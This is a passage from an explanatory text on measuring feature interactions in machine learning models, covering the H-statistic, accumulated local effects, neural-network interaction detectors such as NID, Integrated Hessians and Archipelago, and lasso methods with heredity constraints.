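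F̂ⱼₖₗ − F̂ⱼₖ − F̂ⱼₗ − F̂ₖₗ + F̂ⱼ + F̂ₖ + F̂ₗ

at each case, and its denominator is the sum of F̂ⱼₖₗ². The single-feature curves return with a plus sign because subtracting the three pair surfaces removes each of them twice. The same alternating pattern works for larger groups, and *Woodelf++* (2026) gives the general formula along with a fast algorithm for ensembles of trees.

Friedman and Popescu used the three versions in sequence on 5,000 simulated cases with 100 features, only eight of which affected the outcome. The formula for the outcome contained a product of curves in x₁, x₂ and x₃, an interaction between x₄ and x₅, and additive effects of x₆, x₇ and x₈. The one-against-all scores identified x₁ to x₅ as interacting features. Pairwise scores then showed that x₁ interacted with x₂ and x₃, and that x₄ and x₅ interacted only with each other. The three-way score showed that x₁, x₂ and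 x₃ interacted jointly. By working in this order, they avoided scoring all 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

The scores can take a lot of computation. According to *Feature Interaction*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online book on interpretable machine learning, the pairwise version needs up to 2n² predictions for n cases and the one-against-all version up to 3n². For 1,000 cases, a single pair needs up to two million predictions. Analysts often use a random sample of cases instead, which makes the scores less stable. Using a grid with 12 values per feature, a pair needs 144 predictions per case, or 144,000 for 1,000 cases.

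Some software and papers report H and others report H², so readers have to check which one is given. *A Next-Generation Snow Albedo Parameterization for Climate Modeling using Constrained Machine Learning* (2026) gives H values of 0.04 to 0.18 for the six pairs of features in a small neural network. It squares them and concludes that interactions account for less than 5% of the variance of the prediction. But the pairwise statistic divides by the variation of each pair's own surface, so the squares are shares of that variation. The one-against-all version would measure shares of the prediction's variance.

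### What the denominator does to the ranking

The pairwise denominator includes main effects, so strong main effects lower an interaction's score. If steepness had no main effect in the landslide table, every row mean would be −4.0 and the residuals would stay the same, but H² would rise from 0.03 to 0.02/0.06 = 0.33.

Gao and Sun show how badly this can distort a ranking. Let four independent features each be −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let the true function be 10x₁ + x₁x₂. The fitted model is nearly perfect, but includes a small error term:

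F = 10x₁ + x₁x₂ + ε·x₃x₄

| | Main-effect variance, M | Interaction variance, Δ | H² = Δ/(M + Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real pair (x₁, x₂) | 100 | 1 | 1/101 |
| Spurious pair (x₃, x₄) | 0 | ε² | 1 |

The spurious pair scores 1 no matter how small ε is, because its surface consists entirely of error. Collecting more data would shrink ε without correcting the ranking. Interaction variance ranks the real pair first whenever ε is below 1.

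They also prove exactly when the two scores disagree. Suppose pair u has a larger interaction variance than pair v, and both are above zero. H² ranks v above u if and only if

Mᵤ/Δᵤ > Mᵥ/Δᵥ

This is because H² equals 1/(1 + M/Δ), which depends only on the ratio of main effects to interaction. If all pairs had the same main-effect variance, the two rankings would be identical.

Other researchers had already run into the problem with a standard test function:

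y = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅ + noise

The only true interaction is between x₁ and x₂, and the features from x₆ to x₁₀ are irrelevant. In *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018) fitted boosted trees to such data and were surprised when the H-statistic ranked x₈ with x₉ and x₇ with x₁₀ as the strongest interactions. In *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021) fitted a random forest to 1,000 cases. H detected the real pair but also gave high scores to many pairs of irrelevant features. Most of these high scores disappeared when they dropped the denominator of H.

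Friedman and Popescu anticipated this objection, writing that their ratio tests whether an interaction is present in the model rather than whether it matters much to the predictions. By that standard, a score of 1 for x₃ and x₄ is correct, since the fitted model does contain their product. They use a null distribution to test whether the product is more than noise. For analysts who want only influential interactions, they suggest replacing the denominator with the total variation of the model. In the example this is 101 + ε², so the real pair scores 1/(101 + ε²) and the spurious pair ε²/(101 + ε²). Because every pair now has the same denominator, the ranking matches that of interaction variance if both use the same grid or cases. Gao and Sun's criticism therefore applies to the usual ratio but not to this alternative.

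Friedman and Popescu also advise calculating interactions only for features that are important to the model, which would exclude x₃ and x₄ when ε is small. The R Project's *h2 pairwise*, a help page for the hstats software package, suggests choosing the features with the strongest overall interactions instead. It recommends comparing pairs by the square root of the numerator's average, as Inglis and colleagues do.

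This square root has the units of the model's output, so an analyst can judge whether it is large enough to matter. A value of 0.14 in log-odds corresponds to a change of about 15% in the odds. H has no such interpretation, and *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) notes that there are no agreed thresholds for calling a value strong, moderate or weak.

H² can exceed 1 when analysts calculate it at the observed cases. For the function (x₁ − x₂)² with standard normal features, H² is 0.5 if the features are independent and 20.5 if their correlation is 0.8. At that correlation, most cases have similar values of x₁ and x₂, so the function hardly varies over the data, although its main effects and its interaction each vary a lot and largely cancel. H² cannot exceed 1 on a grid that pairs every value of one feature with every value of the other and weights all pairs equally.

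### Predictions where there are no data

Partial dependence pairs each value of one feature with every value of the others, including combinations that never occur. If annual rainfall and elevation are strongly and positively correlated, for example, the corners of their partial dependence surface may correspond to very wet lowlands and very dry peaks that are absent from the data. The model still returns predictions for these combinations, but the data do not constrain those predictions.

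*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) shows how correlated features can distort partial dependence, using 200 cases scattered closely around the line x₂ = x₁. The outcome is x₁ + x₂², without noise, and the model is a decision tree with 100 leaves. At low values of x₁, the partial dependence curve is much too high because it averages in predictions for cases with low x₁ and high x₂, where there are no data and the tree overestimates the outcome. Such errors can also make a pair's partial dependence surface look non-additive when the true function is additive.

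Dropping the denominator of H² does not solve this. Inglis and colleagues changed x₅ in the test function so that its correlation with x₄ was about 0.92. Even without the denominator, H² then showed a moderate interaction between the two features in the random forest, although their true effects are additive.

When features are correlated, a model can also fit an interaction in place of a curved effect, just as a regression can with a product. To discourage this in trees, Friedman and Popescu favour features already used on the same path, multiplying their scores by a constant greater than 1 when the algorithm compares possible splits. They recommend the largest constant that doesn't reduce accuracy on held-out data.

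### Accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects (ALE), which Apley proposed, reduce the need for extrapolation by using only small changes around observed cases. For a pair of features, the method works as follows:

1. Divide each feature's range into K intervals, which gives a grid of K² rectangles.
2. For each case, predict the outcome at the four corners of its rectangle, keeping the case's other features fixed, and take the difference of differences.
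3. Average these differences over the cases in each rectangle.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest corner of the grid to each point, which gives a surface.
5. Subtract the surface's own main effects, also calculated with ALE, and then its mean.

*Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) explains that, for single features, taking differences removes the main effects of the other features, and averaging only over cases with similar values avoids extrapolation. In Apley's example, x₂ stays fixed as x₁ moves across an interval, so the x₂² term cancels exactly. The ALE curves stay close to the true effects, while the partial dependence curves do not.

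ALE also needs fewer predictions. For a pair of features, it takes 4n predictions however fine the grid is, while partial dependence takes K²n, which is 625 times as many when K = 50. Apley fitted boosted trees to census data on 30,162 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The ALE surface for age and weekly hours took about 15 seconds to compute with K = 50, while partial dependence took about 35 minutes with K = 20. The two plots were nearly identical, so correlation between features does not always distort partial dependence plots.

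An ALE surface must be read as carefully as a residual table. As weekly hours increase from 35 to 80, Apley's surface rises by 0.3 for 25-year-olds and falls by 0.5 for 75-year-olds. The model still predicts higher earnings for 75-year-olds who work longer hours, because adding the main effect of hours turns the fall of 0.5 into a rise of about 0.6.

Empty rectangles are still a weakness because the average in step 3 is undefined where there are no cases, and every point further along the grid depends on that average. Apley's plot marks the empty rectangles in black.

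Analysts can also build interaction scores from ALE. The scikit-explain library does this and calls the result the Friedman H-statistic on its page *Feature Interactions*. These scores are not directly comparable with those from partial dependence. If f = x₁x₂ and the features are standard normal with correlation 0.8, partial dependence gives flat main effects and an interaction variance of 1 on a grid that pairs every value of x₁ with every value of x₂ at equal weight. ALE gives each feature a U-shaped main effect, 0.4(x² − 1), and the remaining pair surface has a variance of only 0.13 over the data. (The formula printed in Apley's paper omits a factor of ½ and would give 0.8 instead of 0.4.) The generalised functional ANOVA leaves a variance of 0.08. The pair surfaces from all three methods have the same mixed derivative, and the methods differ only in how much they assign to main effects.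 Apley calls the choice between partial dependence and ALE largely academic here, because main effects shouldn't be interpreted alone when the interaction is strong.

ALE cannot correct for a model that has learned the wrong pair. Gao and Sun consider a true interaction x₁x₂ and a feature x₃ that is a noisy copy of x₁. A model may represent part of the interaction as x₃x₂, for example by learning 0.5x₁x₂ + 0.5x₃x₂. Both partial dependence and ALE will then show an interaction between x₃ and x₂ that exists in the model but not in the process that produced the data.

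### Interactions that average out

A pair surface can also miss an interaction completely. Let f = x₁x₂x₃, where x₃ has a mean of zero. With x₁ set to a and x₂ set to b, the partial dependence is

a × b × (mean of x₃) = 0

for every a and b. The residual table for x₁ and x₂ contains only zeros, although the effect of x₁ depends on x₂ in every case where x₃ is not zero. If all three features have means of zero, all three pair surfaces are flat. The pairwise H² is then 0/0, and in a fitted model it becomes a ratio of two small errors.

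The same cancellation can happen between groups. If rain and steepness reinforced each other on loose soil and offset each other by the same amount on rock, their surface could look additive in a region with both types of ground. ALE has this problem too, because it averages the differences across the cases in each rectangle.

Friedman and Popescu's definition of an interaction squares the mixed derivative before averaging, so it detects interactions whose sign varies from case to case. For x₁x₂x₃, the mixed derivative with respect to x₁ and x₂ is x₃, and the average of x₃² is above zero even if x₃ averages zero. The pairwise H-statistic averages before squaring, so positive and negative interactions can cancel. Computing a residual table for each case and averaging the squared tables would prevent this.

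The one-against-all and three-way scores also detect this interaction. Both equal 1 for x₁x₂x₃ if the three features are independent with means of zero. An analyst who starts with one-against-all scores, as Friedman and Popescu do, would therefore notice that all three features interact with something, while one who scores only pairs would find no interaction. Scoring every triple takes much more computation than scoring every pair, because there are usually far more triples and each needs a three-dimensional grid.

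## Finding interactions inside a neural network

Interaction variance and the H-statistic use only a model's predictions. With a neural network, analysts can also examine the weights and derivatives directly, which often takes much less computation than running the model on a grid for every pair of features.

### Where features can interact

Hidden units sit between a network's inputs and its output. They usually apply a nonlinear function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer.

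Slope and rain can interact in a neural network only if both reach a common unit through nonzero weights and that unit responds nonlinearly. Adding units together does not create interactions, so if no unit depends on both features, the output is the sum of a function that leaves out rain and a function that leaves out slope, and the two do not interact. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, prove the same for groups of features of any size.

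Features that share a unit do not always interact. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) equals x₁ + x₂, because the second unit cancels the nonlinearity of the first. Tsang and colleagues consider exact cancellation very unlikely in a trained network. A unit also creates no interaction in the data if its weighted sum is positive for every case, because ReLU leaves positive sums unchanged.

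Training rarely makes a weight exactly zero, so every feature is usually connected to every unit. A useful method therefore has to measure how strongly the features combine.

### Neural Interaction Detection

Neural Interaction Detection (NID), the method of Tsang and colleagues, scores a group of features I at unit i of the first hidden layer:

ωᵢ(I) = zᵢ × μ(|wᵢ,I|)

Here |wᵢ,I| holds the absolute weights from the group's features to the unit, μ is a type of average, and zᵢ measures how much the unit can influence the output.

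The average must be zero if any weight is zero. A unit with weights of 2 and 0 ignores the second feature, so it can't make the two interact, yet the arithmetic mean would give a strength of 1. The average should also respond more to growth in small weights than in large ones. These conditions rule out the maximum, the arithmetic mean and the root mean square. Of the remaining candidates, the minimum recovered the most true interactions in tests. It also has some mathematical support, because in the best quadratic approximation to ReLU(α₁x₁ + α₂x₂) for features between −1 and 1, the size of the product coefficient is always 0.6 to 0.75 times the smaller absolute weight.

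NID computes zᵢ by multiplying the absolute weights along each path from the unit to the output and adding up the products. Suppose unit A receives x₁, x₂ and x₃ with weights 2, −1.5 and 0.1. It feeds two second-layer units with weights 0.5 and −1, which feed the output with weights 2 and 0.5. Then z = 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. The pair x₁ and x₂ has a strength of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, while any group that includes x₃ has a strength of 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15.

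This z is an upper bound on the unit's influence. If both second-layer units are active, the two paths partly cancel, and the output changes by only 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 per unit of A.

To find groups of any size, NID uses a greedy ranking. Each first-layer unit proposes its two most heavily weighted features, then its top three, and so on, and NID adds up each group's strengths over the units that proposed it. With 30 features and 140 units, this gives at most 4,060 proposals, compared with about a billion possible groups. Suppose the network also has a unit B, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.9 and a z of 1:

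| | Unit A | Unit B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | 2.25 | not proposed | 2.25 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| x₁, x₃ | not proposed | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The three-way group ranks above the pair x₁ and x₃ because it was a candidate at both units. NID then drops the pair as redundant. A simpler version of NID scores every pair at every unit.

### Keeping main effects out

A network can represent a main effect with units that also receive other features, which creates spurious interactions. Tsang and colleagues therefore give each feature a small side network and add its output to the main network's. They penalise large weights in the main network, which tends to shift main effects to the side networks.

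"Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights" tested NID on ten formulas with known interactions, using 30,000 simulated cases for each. It used AUROC to measure how well each method ranked interacting pairs of features above non-interacting pairs. NID averaged 0.92 with or without side networks, compared with 0.76 for the H-statistic and 0.87 for Additive Groves, a tree-based method that took orders of magnitude longer than NID.

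Although the averages are equal, side networks raised the score from 0.85 to nearly 1 on one formula with strong main effects and lowered it from 0.98 to 0.70 on another. The second formula contains √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²), which three separate U-shaped curves approximate well, so the side networks fitted a real interaction as main effects.

On four real datasets, Tsang and colleagues added the top-ranked groups to an additive model one at a time. The selected groups recovered at least 98% of the full network's advantage over the additive model. For California house prices, the top group was longitude and latitude. For distinguishing the letters A–M from N–Z, the top group contained all 16 features, so adding it amounts to refitting the whole network.

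### Where reading the weights fails

NID's score depends on how a network represents a function, as Janizek and colleagues point out. For example, x₁ + x₂ has no interaction, but NID gives it an interaction strength of 2 if the network computes it as ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂). The strength is zero if the network instead uses two separate ReLU units for each feature. A penalty on absolute weights would favour the first version, whose absolute weights add up to 6 instead of 8, unless unpenalised side networks can model each feature's individual effect.

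NID can also miss interactions because it examines only the first layer. If one first-layer unit receives only x₁, another receives only x₂, and a second-layer unit combines them, the features may interact strongly, but NID assigns their interaction a strength of zero.

Tsang and colleagues also report that the greedy ranking often merges linked pairs, as in x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, into one three-way interaction, and that correlated features can produce both false and missed interactions. In a 2026 comparison by Gao and Sun, NID placed 67% of true pairs in its top 15, while Integrated Hessians placed 94%.

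### Integrated Hessians

Integrated Hessians, which Janizek and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses a network's derivatives instead of its weights. It builds on Integrated Gradients, a method for scoring single features. Integrated Gradients compares a case x with a baseline x′, moves in a straight line from one to the other, and adds up each feature's effect along the way:

φᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

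The score φᵢ is itself a function of all the features, so Integrated Gradients can explain it too. The result, Γᵢⱼ, measures how much feature j contributes to the score of feature i. For two different features it is

Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′)(xⱼ − xⱼ′) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

For i = j, the formula has an extra term with the first derivative:

Γᵢᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα dβ + (xᵢ − xᵢ′)² ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ² dα dβ

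with both derivatives taken at the same points as before.

The method satisfies several axioms:

- **Completeness:** all the entries add up to f(x) − f(x′), and each row adds up to that feature's Integrated Gradients score.
- **Self-completeness:** if a feature's interaction entries are all zero, its diagonal entry equals its Integrated Gradients score.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that compute the same function get the same entries, which NID does not guarantee.

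Like the Shapley indices, the method also satisfies linearity and symmetry, and Γᵢⱼ equals Γⱼᵢ.

### Half of a product lands on the diagonal

Suppose we use Integrated Gradients to explain the output of f = x₁x₂ at (2, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0). At a fraction α of the way along the straight path from the baseline to the input, the derivative with respect to x₁ is 3α, so the score of x₁ is 2 × 3 × ½ = 3. The score of x₂ is 3 × 2 × ½ = 3.

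The mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, and the double integral of αβ is ¼, so Γ₁₂ = 2 × 3 × ¼ = 1.5. On the diagonal, Γ₁₁ = 2 × 3 × ¼ = 1.5 and Γ₂₂ = 3 × 2 × ¼ = 1.5. The four entries sum to 6, as completeness requires, but half of that is on the diagonal.

Janizek and colleagues interpret the diagonal entry as a feature's main effect after subtracting its interactions, but this doesn't fit the example, because neither feature changes the output while the other stays at zero. The entries are equal because the score of x₁, x₁x₂/2, is also a product, and Integrated Gradients again divides it equally between the two features. SHAP interaction values with the same baseline would put 3 in each off-diagonal cell and 0 on the diagonal.

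Doubling the off-diagonal entries would correct this example but not others, such as x₁²x₂ with a baseline of zero, where five ninths of the total is on the diagonal. A nonzero off-diagonal entry still shows that two features interact, and its sign and size are useful for comparisons. A diagonal entry can be read as a main effect only if the rest of its row is zero.

The entries also depend on the baseline:

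| | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Γ₁₁ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Γ₂₂ | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁, each | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 6 | 5 |

If a feature has the same value in the case and the baseline, all its interaction entries are zero, however strongly it interacts elsewhere. When no single baseline is an obvious choice, Janizek and colleagues average the results over many baselines from the training data.

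### Why ReLU networks need smoothing

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero within each piece. A formula based on second derivatives therefore misses the network's interactions, which come from the changes in slope where the pieces meet.

For yes-or-no features, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes AND. Going from (0, 0) to (1, 1) raises the output from 0 to 1. Applying the formula directly gives off-diagonal entries of 0 and diagonal entries of about 0.15 each. These sum to 0.31 instead of 1, so completeness fails.

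Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with SoftPlus, (1/β) log(1 + e^(βu)), only when they calculate the explanation, so the network needs no retraining. SoftPlus smooths ReLU's corner at zero and approaches ReLU as β grows. For AND, a large β gives two off-diagonal entries of about 0.17 and two diagonal entries of about 0.33, which add up to 1. A smaller β makes the integral easier to approximate but changes the function more. In practice, 50 to 300 points along the path are usually enough to approximate it.

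Integrating the second derivatives along a path also works better than using only their values at the case itself. In a network that has learned XOR, the output is nearly flat around all four combinations of the features, so the second derivatives there are close to zero. Integrated Hessians still finds a negative interaction at (1, 1), where each feature alone would raise the output but the two together do not.

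Integrated Hessians can also suggest hypotheses to check. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on 12,362 measurements of how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs. Venetoclax was the most important feature, but its effect varied between samples. Integrated Hessians attributed part of this variation to a negative interaction with artemisinin, and additional data confirmed the interaction. Janizek and colleagues warn that the interaction values describe the model, which may have learned confounded relationships.

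### Archipelago

Archipelago avoids derivatives. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, calculate the ordinary difference of differences by switching two features between their values in the case being explained (the target) and a baseline:

ωᵢⱼ = [(f(both) − f(i only) − f(j only) + f(neither)) / (hᵢhⱼ)]²

Here "both" means that both features have their target values, and h is the distance between a feature's target and baseline values. The result depends on the values of the other features, so Archipelago calculates ωᵢⱼ once with all of them at their target values and once with all of them at their baseline values, then averages the two. The number of predictions needed to score all pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

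For f = x₁x₂x₃, with a target of (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of zeros, x₁ and x₂ score 1 in the target context and 0 in the baseline context, for an average of 0.5. Squaring before averaging prevents interactions of opposite sign from cancelling, as they can in the pairwise H-statistic.

Testing for an interaction in only two contexts can still miss it. Suppose a model outputs 1 when three features have their target values and three others have their baseline values, and 0 otherwise. Archipelago gives every pair of features a score of zero. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu assume that such mixtures of target and baseline values don't matter, which is plausible when the baseline is a blank word or a black image. It is less plausible for landslide data, where every value of slope and rainfall is meaningful.

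In the Archipelago paper's synthetic tests, the method ranked every true pair above every false one on four functions, while NID and the Shapley indices did little better than guessing on three of them. But these three functions were designed to suit Archipelago's contexts. Most of their interactions involved 20 features and appeared only when all 20 had their target values, or all had their baseline values.

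After ranking the pairs, Archipelago merges pairs that share a feature, which produces separate groups. It then gives each group an attribution, which is the change from the baseline prediction when only the features in that group have their target values. The analyst has to choose how many pairs to keep, and one spurious pair can join two unrelated groups.

This attribution measures the total effect of a group of features, while an interaction score measures how much their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose "bad" and "awful" each lower a review's sentiment score by 2 when they appear alone, and lower it by 3 in total when they appear together. Archipelago's attribution for the phrase is −3. The interaction score, a difference of differences, is −3 + 2 + 2 = +1, because the second word lowers the score by less than the first. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu argue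 that people will misread a positive score for two negative words. Janizek and colleagues also find positive interactions between negative adjectives, and interpret them as evidence of saturation.

On movie reviews, Archipelago's attributions had a correlation of 0.84 with human ratings of the sentiment of whole phrases, compared with 0.13 for Integrated Hessians. These ratings include the separate effects of the words in each phrase, so the comparison does not show which method measures interactions better.

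### Networks with multiplication built in

Some models include products in their formula, so that analysts can calculate interaction weights without a separate detection method. Factorisation machines, which Steffen Rendle introduced in 2010, are an early example:

ŷ = w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ xᵢxⱼ

Each feature has a short vector, and the weight on the product of two features is the inner product of their vectors. If slope has the vector (1, 0.5) and rain has (2, −1), their interaction weight is 1 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.5. With 1,000 features and vectors of length 10, the model learns 10,000 numbers instead of 499,500 separate weights.

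Sharing vectors also helps with rare combinations. *Robust Ranking of Port Impacts from Impending Tropical Cyclones* (2026) applies factorisation machines to ports and storms, where a pair of characteristics may seldom occur together. Other combinations that include either characteristic still help to estimate the pair's weight.

The disadvantage is that each feature must use the same vector for all its interactions. In advertising data, for example, gender may interact strongly with the type of website but weakly with country. Field-weighted factorisation machines therefore add a separate strength for each pair of fields, such as gender and country. *tensorFM* (Mazzetto, Khalili and colleagues, 2026) extends these strengths to groups of three or more fields. It restricts the table of strengths to a simple form, so prediction time grows in proportion to the number of fields instead of its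 square or cube. As in other models with pair terms, the learned weights may contain main effects until an analyst purifies them.

Bilinear layers bring multiplication into deeper networks. Many language models use gated units, which multiply one weighted sum by a nonlinear function of another. A bilinear unit leaves out the nonlinear function and multiplies the two sums directly. With weights (1, 2) and (3, −1), it computes

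(x₁ + 2x₂)(3x₁ − x₂) = 3x₁² + 5x₁x₂ − 2x₂²

so its interaction weight is exactly 5. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, arrange such coefficients in a symmetric matrix for each output, with half of the 5 on each side of the diagonal. They then rotate the axes to turn the matrix into a sum of squares, one for each of several input patterns. Often a few patterns account for most of the output.

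In a small language model trained on children's stories, Pearce and colleagues found an output feature that promotes positive words. It activates when a negation such as "not" occurs together with input features that promote negative words, and neither is enough alone. Two patterns reproduce the feature's activity with a correlation of 0.66. They say they picked this example deliberately. Bilinear layers are as accurate as ordinary gated layers for the same training time and slightly less accurate for the same amount of data.

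The weights are easy to interpret only if the layer's inputs and outputs are. In a shallow image classifier, the inputs are pixels and the outputs are classes. In a deep language model, researchers first need to identify meaningful features. They often use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that represent the model's internal activity as a small number of active features. These networks usually reconstruct the activity by adding up one contribution per feature, but *PolySAE* (2026) also includes products of two or three features. Its learned pair strengths have a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the features occur together, so they don't simply reflect that frequency.

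Product units go further by learning the exponents:

y = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … = exp(w₁ log x₁ + w₂ log x₂ + …)

A product unit with exponents of 1 and 1 multiplies its two inputs, and with exponents of 1 and −1 it divides the first by the second. *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks* (Li, Jaekel and Dellen, 2026) combines these units with shortcut connections that make training more stable. On the standard test function in which only x₁ and x₂ interact, the resulting network's error was 54% lower than an ordinary network's. It had the lowest error on four of six benchmarks, but the highest of five models on the concrete strength benchmark.

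The units multiply hidden features that already mix the original features, so the learned exponents do not measure interactions between them. Li and colleagues instead use the same difference of differences as Archipelago, averaging its absolute value over many pairs of cases. In their network, the true pair received 61% of the total interaction strength, and the 44 pairs that do not interact received the other 39%. The true pair received 31% in the ordinary network.

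*Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks* (Richman, Scognamiglio and Wüthrich, 2025) avoids this problem by restricting each unit to at most two of the original features, so an analyst can inspect every interaction directly.

### Interactions that come from training

The product-unit experiment used noiseless data, so its false interactions came from imperfect learning. Networks trained on noisy data also fit some of the noise, and Gao and Sun note that a fitted model has some interaction between nearly every pair of features. Integrated Hessians and Archipelago can correctly measure an interaction that comes from noise, even though it would disappear in a network trained on new data.

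Retraining on the same data can also change the results, because networks start from random weights. On one of the ten formulas, NID's score without side networks had a standard deviation of 0.07 across runs, even after Tsang, Cheng and Liu removed the best and worst runs. In the bilinear image classifiers of Pearce and colleagues, the most important pattern for each digit was more stable, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 across training runs, where 1 means identical. But stability across runs on the same data is weak evidence that an interaction is real, because every run may fit the same noise.

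## Deciding which candidate interactions to keep

Fifteen features make 105 pairs, and 50 features make 1,225. A fitted model shows some interaction for nearly every pair, because it fits noise as well as real effects. If none of the 1,225 pairs truly interacted, testing each at the 5% level would still select about 61.

When the real interactions are known, we can measure how well a selection method works by its false discovery proportion and its power. The false discovery proportion is the share of selected interactions that are not real, and power is the share of real interactions that the method selects. Some methods aim to limit the false discovery rate, which is the average false discovery proportion over repeated datasets.

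### Penalised regression over products

A simple approach is to put every product into a regression and use a penalty to remove most of them. The lasso chooses the coefficients that minimise

½ Σ (y − ŷ)² + λ Σ |coefficient|

The first sum runs over cases and the second over features and products. If the terms are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the lasso moves each ordinary estimate towards zero by a fixed amount, and sets it to zero if it is smaller than that amount. With a shift of 0.3, an estimate of 0.8 becomes 0.5 and an estimate of 0.2 becomes 0. A larger λ increases the shift and leaves fewer terms in the model.

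Bien, Taylor and Tibshirani (2013) call this the all-pairs lasso in *A lasso for hierarchical interactions*. With 30 features, it selects from 30 main effects and 435 products, treating both kinds of term alike.

Heredity restricts which products may enter the model. Strong heredity requires both features in a product to have main effects in the model, while weak heredity requires at least one. The main argument for heredity is the same as for marginality, that a feature's zero point is usually arbitrary. Bien and colleagues give two more arguments. The first comes from the statistician David Cox, who expected large main effects to come with appreciable interactions more often than small ones do. Concentrating the search on features with large main effects therefore makes better use of limited data.

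The other argument for heredity is that it reduces the number of features that must be measured. A model with four main effects and all six of their products needs only four features for its ten coefficients, while a model with ten products that share no features needs 20. When Bien and colleagues classified olive oils by their fatty acids, models with five coefficients needed an average of four acids with heredity and six without it.

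For each feature, the hierarchical lasso limits the sum of the absolute coefficients of all the feature's products to roughly the size of its main effect. The exact limit is somewhat looser, which makes the problem easier to solve. If a feature's products would exceed the limit, the method penalises them more and the main effect less until the limit holds.

*Learning interactions through hierarchical group-lasso regularization* (Lim and Hastie, 2013) presents glinternet, a method that enforces strong heredity by grouping coefficients. It puts two features and their product in one group, and its penalty makes the group's coefficients all zero or all nonzero. The penalty on a group is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients. If a group already has two main effects of 1, adding a product coefficient of 1 raises this square root from √2 to √3, an increase of 0.32.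 Without the main effects, adding the same product raises it from 0 to 1. As a result, glinternet finds interactions that come with main effects before it finds interactions without them.

With 10,000 features there are about 50 million pairs, too many to fit at once. Lim and Hastie suggest taking the 100 features most strongly related to the current residuals and pairing each with all the others, which leaves about a million candidates. This excludes pairs in which neither feature shows any signal on its own.

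### Where heredity fails

A product of two independent features with means of zero has no main effects. A stepwise search that adds main effects first, and then considers only products of the features it has added, will therefore usually add neither feature and never test their product.

The hierarchical lasso is less rigid because it estimates main effects and products together. A strong product can bring its own main effects into the model, although they would be spurious. Bien and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data with 100 cases and 30 features:

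| True model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Interactions only between features with main effects | Methods with heredity predicted best |
| Interactions only between features without main effects, plus main effects elsewhere | The hierarchical lasso predicted better than the all-pairs lasso |
| Interactions only | The all-pairs lasso predicted best |
| Main effects only | Methods with heredity beat the all-pairs methods |

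The second result is surprising because the true model violates heredity. The all-pairs lasso found more of the correct interactions, but with 435 products among its candidates it missed main effects, and main effects made up three quarters of the signal. Stepwise selection with heredity did about as badly as a model with no interactions in both the second and third cases.

Heredity is a reasonable assumption for rainfall and slope. Both are positive, and if they are independent and each has a standard deviation of half its mean, main effects make up 89% of the variance of their product. A method that requires main effects would therefore find the interaction easily. Heredity is much riskier for features that act like XOR, where the direction of one feature's effect depends on the value of the other.

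### Marginal traces and low-rank structure

Two methods from 2025 relax heredity. SDAMI, the sparse deep additive model of Hung and colleagues, allows a product without main effects in the final model, but still uses single-feature signals to narrow the search. It works in three stages:

1. Fit a sparse additive model and keep the features whose curves are not flat. A feature may pass because of its own main effect or because an interaction leaves a trace in its average effect.
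2. Fit curves for the remaining features and surfaces for their pairs, with a group penalty that removes most of them.
3. Train small neural networks for the curves and interactions that remain.

If 10 of 150 features pass the first stage, the number of candidate pairs falls from 11,175 to 45. But the first stage, like a stepwise search, misses a pure product of centred features, because neither feature shows an effect on its own. Hung and colleagues expect such cases to be rare in real data.

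In a test on 150 simulated cases with 150 features, SDAMI recovered 60% of the true effects in the setting described as having only interactions, compared with 11% and none for two other selection methods. It selected about one in 10,000 of the false effects. However, the two interactions in this setting have the form exp(sin x₁ + cos x₂ − 1), which is a product of two positive curves. With features spread evenly from −2.5 to 2.5, as in the test, main effects account for about 85% of the variance of this function. The result therefore shows that SDAMI can find interactions that produce strong main effects, but not that it can find pure interactions, which produce none.

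Nemati, Huang and Xu (2025), in *LIT-LVM*, make no assumption about main effects. They assume instead that the product coefficients follow a pattern. As in a factorisation machine, each feature has a short vector z, and the inner product of two vectors predicts the coefficient of the features' product. LIT-LVM allows departures from the prediction but penalises them:

λ Σ (θⱼₖ − ⟨zⱼ, zₖ⟩)²

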